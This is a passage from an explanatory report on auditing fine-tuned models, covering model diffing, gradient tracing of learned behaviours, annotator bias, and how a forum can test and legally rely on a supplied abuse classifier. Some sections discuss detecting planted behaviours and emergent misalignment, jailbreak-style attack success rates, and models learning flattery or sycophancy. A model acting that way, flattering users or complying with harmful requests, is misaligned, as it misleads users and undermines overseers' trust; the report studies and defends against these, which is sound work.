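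The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its error by favouring that subject whatever the input. When the researchers cancelled the shift along δ, the error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they examined, and the error on ordinary text fell in two of them.

When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With 40,000 added texts, the agent's average score no longer reached the level for identifying even the general subject. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, and ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues recommend adding unrelated data to make test models more realistic, but they can't be sure that this removes every artefact.

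A weak trace therefore doesn't mean that the model learned nothing. Mixing clearly reduced how well one of three models learned the false facts, but the reduction was much smaller in the other two. Output scores may be more sensitive when the trace is weak. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on a small Qwen model and found more relevant tokens with Diff Mining at every mixing ratio, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. Pornographic words also rose in many of the mixed models, perhaps because the web text undid some earlier suppression of them.

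### Finding the features that changed

An average difference blends together everything that changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with a shared dictionary of features, such as one for baking and one for refusing requests. Only a few features can be active at a time. Each has one vector for rebuilding the base model's activation and another for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's, and their lengths show which model uses the feature:

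R = length of base vector / (length of base vector + length of fine-tuned vector)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 0 means almost only the fine-tuned model uses it. Researchers then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and amplify or suppress the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Their training rewards accurate rebuilding of activations, and a small, rare change adds little to the error, so the few active features go to what both models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this with an extra penalty:

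‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_base)z‖²

Here a and b are activations from the base and fine-tuned models, the matrices W hold the features' vectors, and z is how active each feature is. The penalty does not apply to a block of features reserved for structure the two models share, so the remaining features have to account for the difference between them. The training text also includes answers generated by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see.

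The new version found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten test models, while the best older version did so in six. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the behavioural checks. The method needs access to both models' internals and about 200 million tokens of text, compared with 30,000 positions for Diff Mining.

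Some of these features already existed in the base model. With emergent misalignment, amplifying the main feature made the base model misbehave too, as did adding the persona directions in Nadaf's experiment. So a feature that looks specific to the fine-tuned model may be partly inherited.

Apparent differences can also come from the crosscoder itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 toy experiment in which the shared and separate features were known. One apparent difference between the models disappeared when the dictionary was larger relative to the number of features. For a related method, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes retraining the dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model separately, so that the effects of unfamiliar text aren't mistaken for those of fine-tuning.

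Some evidence concerns side effects that nobody planted. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used a crosscoder to predict which subjects three models would get worse at after training to remove hazardous knowledge. The predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses. However, losing knowledge of a whole subject is a much larger change than misreading a greeting.

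### Comparing only the answers

An auditor who can't see scores or internals can still compare what the two models write. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference. Another then scored new answers without being shown which model had written them, and the researchers kept only differences that passed a statistical test corrected for the number of proposals.

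They tested this by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one proposed difference matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. But a persona instruction affects nearly every answer, so it is easier to detect than a bias that appears only when the prompt is in dialect.

| Method | Access to both models | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
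| Diff Mining | Full output scores | A list of favoured tokens |
| Activation differences | Internal activations | Tokens and exaggerated answers |
| Crosscoder | Internal activations, much more computing | Separate features to amplify or suppress |
| Comparing answers | Answers only | Descriptions of differences |

### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Once an auditor has found a suspicious behaviour, gradients can help to find the examples that taught it. An example's gradient, g, describes how its error changes with each weight. A small training step on example z moves the weights by −ηg(z), where η is the learning rate. The error on another example t then changes by about

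−η × g(t)·g(z)

If t is a biased answer and the product g(t)·g(z) is positive, training on z makes that answer more likely. The auditor needs the weights, the training data and some examples of the behaviour, so they must already suspect a bias before they can use this method.

In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough for large datasets by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They first tested the method on two models with emergent misalignment, comparing 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code. They scored each example by how close its gradient was to the gradients of the models' harmful answers. These scores distinguished insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen, little better than chance (0.5),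 and 0.865 for Mistral.

Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of a general instruction dataset whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers, and trained new models on the rest. An automated attack that tries to make models comply with harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time against the new Qwen model, compared with 47.7% against the one trained on all the data. When they instead removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. They tested only general safety, and they describe the patterns in the removed examples, such as failed Python runs, as suggestive.

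The closest test to annotator bias is in Min, Lee and colleagues' *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). They trained a reward model on 15,000 comparisons after switching some labels to favour longer answers, or answers that flattered or agreed with the user. They then searched for the switched labels using influence functions, which refine the gradient comparison by accounting for how the other training examples constrain the weights. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery.

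Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original human labels. Of the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful to a preference for concise answers, people judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This is evidence that the method can find annotators' mistakes, but 38 of the 100 top-ranked comparisons were labelled correctly, so someone has to read them before changing any labels. The method also needs a small set of trusted labels. About 50 were enough when they resembled the training data, but trusted labels from another dataset lowered the AUC to 0.620.

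Gradients can also match because the answers share a format, even when the tasks differ. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presented the same questions in different answer formats. Gradient similarity was about 0.4 between different tasks in the same format, and about zero between the same questions in different kinds of format. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to any behaviour, did as well as or better than the targeted methods with two of three random seeds.

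A behavior may not always come from a small set of examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a related tracing method based on activations to remove 60,000 examples from preference data, but the model's tendency to agree with users did not fall. The cause may also lie earlier in training, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that this tendency was largely established before preference training began.

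### Looking for annotator bias

Most of these tests used a strong change that researchers had planted, often with thousands of examples about one subject. Annotator bias is weaker, and the model learns it together with the task. If a model learns from the forum's labels that a friendly greeting is abusive, it also learns hundreds of real insults from them, and a list of its favoured words might contain little except insults. None of these studies shows that model diffing can separate annotator bias from the task.

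The forum could make the problem easier by comparing two fine-tuned classifiers rather than one with the base. Cross-tuning already requires one classifier trained on the original labels and another trained on a second group's labels. Both have learned to detect abuse, so more of the difference between them should come from the annotators. The forum could run both on 10,000 unlabelled comments, take the 200 whose scores differ most, and list the words unusually common in them.

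The forum should then repeat the comparison with two classifiers trained on the same labels with different random seeds. Words that appear in both lists may reflect only random variation. Words that appear only in the first list are worth testing with paired inputs. This adaptation is untested, but it needs no access to the models' internals and takes very little extra work once the classifiers exist. The forum hardly needs gradients for tracing, because fluent readers can relabel all its dialect comments.

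## Deciding how far to rely on a fine-tuned model

Suppose a second forum wants to use the classifier that the first forum fine-tuned. It can't see the training data or retrain the model, but it can question the supplier, test the classifier on its own comments, and limit which decisions the classifier makes.

### Questions for the supplier

Three kinds of document are meant to inform users about a model and its data. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how someone collected it. A data statement does the same for language data, with more detail about who wrote the texts and who labelled them. A model card describes a trained model, its intended uses and its test results.

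| Question | A useful answer | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model did you use, and which version? | The exact version, and any earlier tuning its maker disclosed | Model card |
| Who labelled the examples, and how did you choose them? | Ten people with equal workloads, three of them fluent in the dialect | Data statement |
| What guidelines did they follow? | The full text, with sample answers and revisions | Datasheet |
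| How often did they disagree, and what did you do about it? | Agreement on shared comments, with separate figures for the dialect | Datasheet |
| How many random seeds did you try? | Ten, with the spread of each group's error rates | Model card |
| How does the model perform for each group? | Error rates, the number of test comments, and who labelled them | Model card |

Answers like "expert annotators" or "tested for bias" are not much use, because the second forum can't check them.

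Model documentation often leaves out the information users most need. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) studied 32,000 model cards and found that completed sections on evaluation and intended uses were much shorter than those on training and limitations.

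Dataset cards have similar gaps. According to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), authors filled in 14 of the 17 recommended subsections more than half the time, but often left the section on biases and other limitations empty. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) found that most cards were incomplete even among the 10,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face.

These studies mostly checked whether a section had any text, so they probably overstate how often a card contains answers to the six questions above. A commercial supplier may keep better records than it publishes, and a customer can ask for them before signing a contract.

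Good test scores from the supplier aren't enough reason to rely on a model either. Stoltz and colleagues describe how developers can make a model look better than it is by choosing weak competitors, testing those competitors under poor settings, or reporting only favourable benchmarks. They cite a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods perform. Stoltz and colleagues conclude that users have to validate a model on their own task.

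### Checking a local sample

The second forum received 100,000 comments last month, and the classifier flagged 12% of them. To check the classifier, the forum draws 400 comments at random, including ones it didn't flag. The forum's moderators label them under its own rules without seeing the classifier's decisions.

| | People flag it | People don't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 28 | 20 | 48 |
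| Model doesn't flag it | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The classifier agrees with the moderators on 93% of comments, but a classifier that never flagged anything would agree on 91%. The other figures in the table are more useful. The moderators judged that only 58% of the flagged comments break the rules, and the classifier misses 8 of the 36 comments they judged to be violations. That is a miss rate of 22%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

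Someone should read the 28 disagreements, because some may come from a difference between the two forums' rules, and better training labels from the supplier would not fix those disagreements.

If 4% of comments are in the minority dialect, the sample contains only about 16 of them. The second forum, like the first, needs a separate sample of roughly 420 dialect comments, labelled by fluent readers, to measure the gap in false positive rates.

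### Correcting the total

The forum may also want to know how much abuse it has, for example to decide how many moderators to hire. The classifier's 12% is too high, because it wrongly flags more comments than it misses. Prediction-powered inference uses the checked sample to correct the total:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers all N comments, and f is 1 if the model flags a comment and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum covers only the n checked comments, and y is 1 if people flag the comment and 0 if they don't. Here the corrected rate is

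0.12 + (8 − 20)/400 = 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09

The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sums:

√(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n) = √(0.1056/100,000 + 0.0691/400) ≈ 0.013

The corrected rate is therefore 9%, plus or minus about 2.6 points.

This correction works for any model, however biased, as long as the checked comments are a random sample of the comments in the total. But a poor model adds little precision. The 400 human labels alone would have given 9% plus or minus 2.8 points, and the classifier's flags on the other comments narrowed that margin only as much as about 70 more labels would have. A refined version multiplies f by a weight in both sums. The best weight here, about 0.56, narrows the margin to 2.2 points.

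When a model handles a group badly, the unweighted correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Suppose the classifier flags 24.2% of the forum's 4,000 dialect comments, and in a human-labeled sample of 500 it wrongly flags 81 and misses 10. The corrected rate is 10%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, compared with 2.6 points using only the 500 human labels.

The margins of error account for chance in which comments were chosen, but not in which moderators were chosen. If the moderators mistake a dialect greeting for an insult, the corrected rate includes their mistake. Correcting the total also doesn't fix individual flags, and about 5,000 of the 12,000 are still wrong.

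### Letting the model abstain

A classifier can abstain by leaving a comment to a person when its score is close to the threshold. The forum can then use its labelled sample to estimate the error rate on the comments that the classifier still decides. Abstaining does not guarantee a lower error rate, but it helps if most errors are near the threshold. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which abstaining on very uncertain predictions noticeably improved fairness.

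Having a classifier abstain when its score is uncertain doesn't prevent confident mistakes, which biased labels tend to produce. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 180 of 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect and 60 of 1,000 other harmless comments. Most of the 180 have high scores because they contain a greeting that the training labels treated as an insult. Abstaining on scores between 30% and 70% might remove 30 of the wrong flags in the dialect and 40 of the others. That would leave 150 and 20, so the dialect would have 7.5 times as many wrong flags as the other comments, up from three times.

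### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction chooses the cases for abstention in a way that does carry a guarantee. Instead of a single label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The second forum can do this with its 400 labelled comments:

1. For each comment, take the probability the model gave to the label that people chose, and subtract it from 1. A high result means the model was badly wrong.
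2. Sort the 400 results and find the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 400 and α = 0.1, this is the 361st smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new comment, keep every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.65, the forum keeps every label with a probability of at least 35%. A comment with an 80% probability of abuse gets the single label "abusive". One with a 55% probability gets both labels, and a person decides.

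If the new comment comes from the same source as the 400, its result is equally likely to take any position when all 401 are ranked. The chance that it falls in the lowest 361 positions is therefore at least 361/401, or just over 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will give many comments both labels.

The 90% is an average over all comments, so results can be very poor for some of them. Moderators consider 91% of the forum's comments acceptable, so a model that called every comment acceptable would meet the guarantee without detecting any abuse. Coverage can also average 90% when it is 60% for the dialect and 91.25% for everything else.

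The forum can calculate q separately for each group, or for each combination of group and label, if it has enough examples. With only 16 dialect comments, q would be the largest of the 16 results, so one odd comment could determine it. Groups with equal coverage can still be treated unequally. If the model is unsure about the dialect, more dialect comments will get both labels, and the people who wrote them will wait longer for a decision.

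The "right" label here is whichever one the forum's moderators chose. If they misread the greeting, the method will cover their mistaken label 90% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds when new comments differ from the 400, for instance after many dialect speakers join.

### When the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice

If a supplier delivers one of ten equally accurate classifiers that differ only in their random seed, the seed may be the only reason the classifier removes a particular user's comment.

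In their study of this problem in hiring, Ganesh and colleagues call two models indistinguishable if they differ by no more than a set amount on every measure the developer cares about. When such models disagree about an applicant, that person can't learn from past results which applications are worth the effort, and any improvement they make may not help after the next update. Some groups face more of this arbitrariness than others, which the researchers argue could count as discrimination under Canadian employment law.

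The problem gets worse when many organisations use the same model. Suppose half of all equally accurate classifiers would flag a particular comment. If ten forums each trained their own, and the results were independent, the chance that all ten would flag it is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same classifier, the chance is 1 in 2. The average number of removals is the same, but with a shared classifier, an author whose comment is flagged on one forum can't post it on any of the others. Hiring software can also be widely shared. Ganesh and colleagues report that one recruitment company, HireVue, serves more than a third of the 100 largest American companies.

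Users should ask the supplier for the average score over several training runs, or at least a list of the comments on which the runs disagree. Ganesh and colleagues warn that training many versions of a large model can cost too much. Several versions trained on one dataset will also share its arbitrary features. If the supplier offers only one run, a person should decide the cases near the threshold.

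### Human review and appeals

Reviewing all 12,000 flags at 30 seconds per comment takes 100 hours a month. If the reviewers wrongly uphold half of the 5,000 mistaken flags, the forum still removes 2,500 harmless comments. The reviewers never see the roughly 2,000 abusive comments that the classifier missed, so they should also read a random sample of unflagged comments.

Reviewers may go along with the classifier. The forum can test this by hiding the flags on some flagged comments and mixing those comments with unflagged ones. If reviewers uphold 95% of the flags they can see but only 58% of the hidden ones, the visible flags are influencing them. A reviewer who can't read the dialect will probably repeat the classifier's mistakes whether or not the flags are visible. Reviewers' decisions can also spread a bias if the supplier uses them as new training labels.

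Authors need a way to appeal to someone other than the first reviewer. The forum should tell them that a model flagged the comment and which rule it applied. Appeals about comments written in a dialect should go to someone fluent in that dialect. The forum should also store the model version and score with each decision.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of bias because groups may differ in how often they appeal. Suppose the forum wrongly removes 180 dialect comments and 60 others. If users successfully appeal 5% of the dialect removals and 20% of the others, the forum records 9 mistakes in the dialect and 12 elsewhere, even though it wrongly removed three times as many dialect comments.

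### Retesting after an update

After an update, the forum should run the old and new versions on the same labelled comments and count the changed decisions. Suppose the new version corrects 18 mistakes among the 400 and makes 12 new ones. The net gain is 6 comments, or 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the forum can't tell whether accuracy has improved. But 30 decisions have changed, or 7.5% of the sample, which would mean about 7,500 comments a month. The forum should read those 30 comments and repeat its tests on the dialect sample.

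The earlier corrections no longer apply either. If the new version flags 15% of comments because the supplier lowered the threshold, subtracting the old 3 points would give a rate of 12% even though the amount of abuse has not changed. The conformal value q also needs recalculating. The forum should withhold some labelled comments from the supplier, which could otherwise train on them, and add new ones regularly because language changes even if the model stays the same. The contract should require notice of every update and let the forum keep the old version while it tests the new one.

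### The legal position in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these steps, but its main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those duties. High-risk systems include certain safety components of products covered by the Act's Annex I and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Flagging forum comments is not listed in Annex III, though a separate law, the Digital Services Act, regulates content moderation. A company that fine-tuned the same base model to rank job applicants would have to plan for the high-risk rules.

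The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new dates for high-risk systems in July 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Already applies |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
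| Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that are on the market before their date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 10 of the amended AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, sets the duties on data quality. Providers of high-risk systems must manage how they collect, annotate and label data, examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't set a minimum number of annotators or a required level of agreement between them. Technical standards might add such details. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),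 a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

Testing for bias often requires data about ethnicity or religion, which EU law restricts. Under the new Article 4a, providers and users of AI systems may process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases and other data would not be enough. They must protect it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require providers or users of ordinary systems, or users of high-risk ones, to test for bias.

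Fine-tuning can make a company a "provider", with a provider's legal duties, in two ways, the first of which concerns the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and new data. This comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. If the original compute is unknown, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model with three passes over the first forum's 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than one two-millionth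 of the threshold.

A company can also become a provider through the system it builds on the model, regardless of how much compute it uses. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could be enough if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. It is less clear when fine-tuning an existing high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the think tank CERRE.

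The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a company should check for such a statement before fine-tuning.

Providers of general-purpose models must also tell companies that build on those models about the type, origin and selection of the training data. Models released under a genuinely free and open licence can be exempt unless they pose systemic risks, but their makers must still publish a summary of the training content. The first forum may therefore get only that summary.

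From December 2027, Article 26 will require organisations that use Annex III systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is sufficiently representative. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

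Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It is not in the postponed chapter, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until then. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the responsible national authority.

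### Matching the decision to the evidence

No law or study establishes exactly how much evidence is enough, so the table below is a judgement. "Low stakes" means that a mistake does little harm, as when flags only determine which comments a moderator reads first. "Medium stakes" means that people can reverse the harm, as when the forum removes a comment and the author can appeal. "High stakes" covers decisions about jobs, benefits or schooling. "Use with review" means that a competent person makes the final decision on each case that could harm someone, and that the organisation also checks a random sample of the rest.

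The second forum's local sample has only about 16 dialect comments, so a person should confirm each removal until the forum has properly tested the model on the dialect. After a model update, an organisation should go back to the first row until it has repeated its tests.

| Evidence available | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier's overall scores | Use with review | Do not use | Do not use |
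| A local random sample with acceptable errors, but no reliable group results | Use | Use with review | Do not use |
| Acceptable local results for each relevant group, checked by people who know the group, and stable across training runs | Use | Use | Use with review |
| Local results that show a large gap between groups | Use with review | Do not use for the affected group | Do not use |
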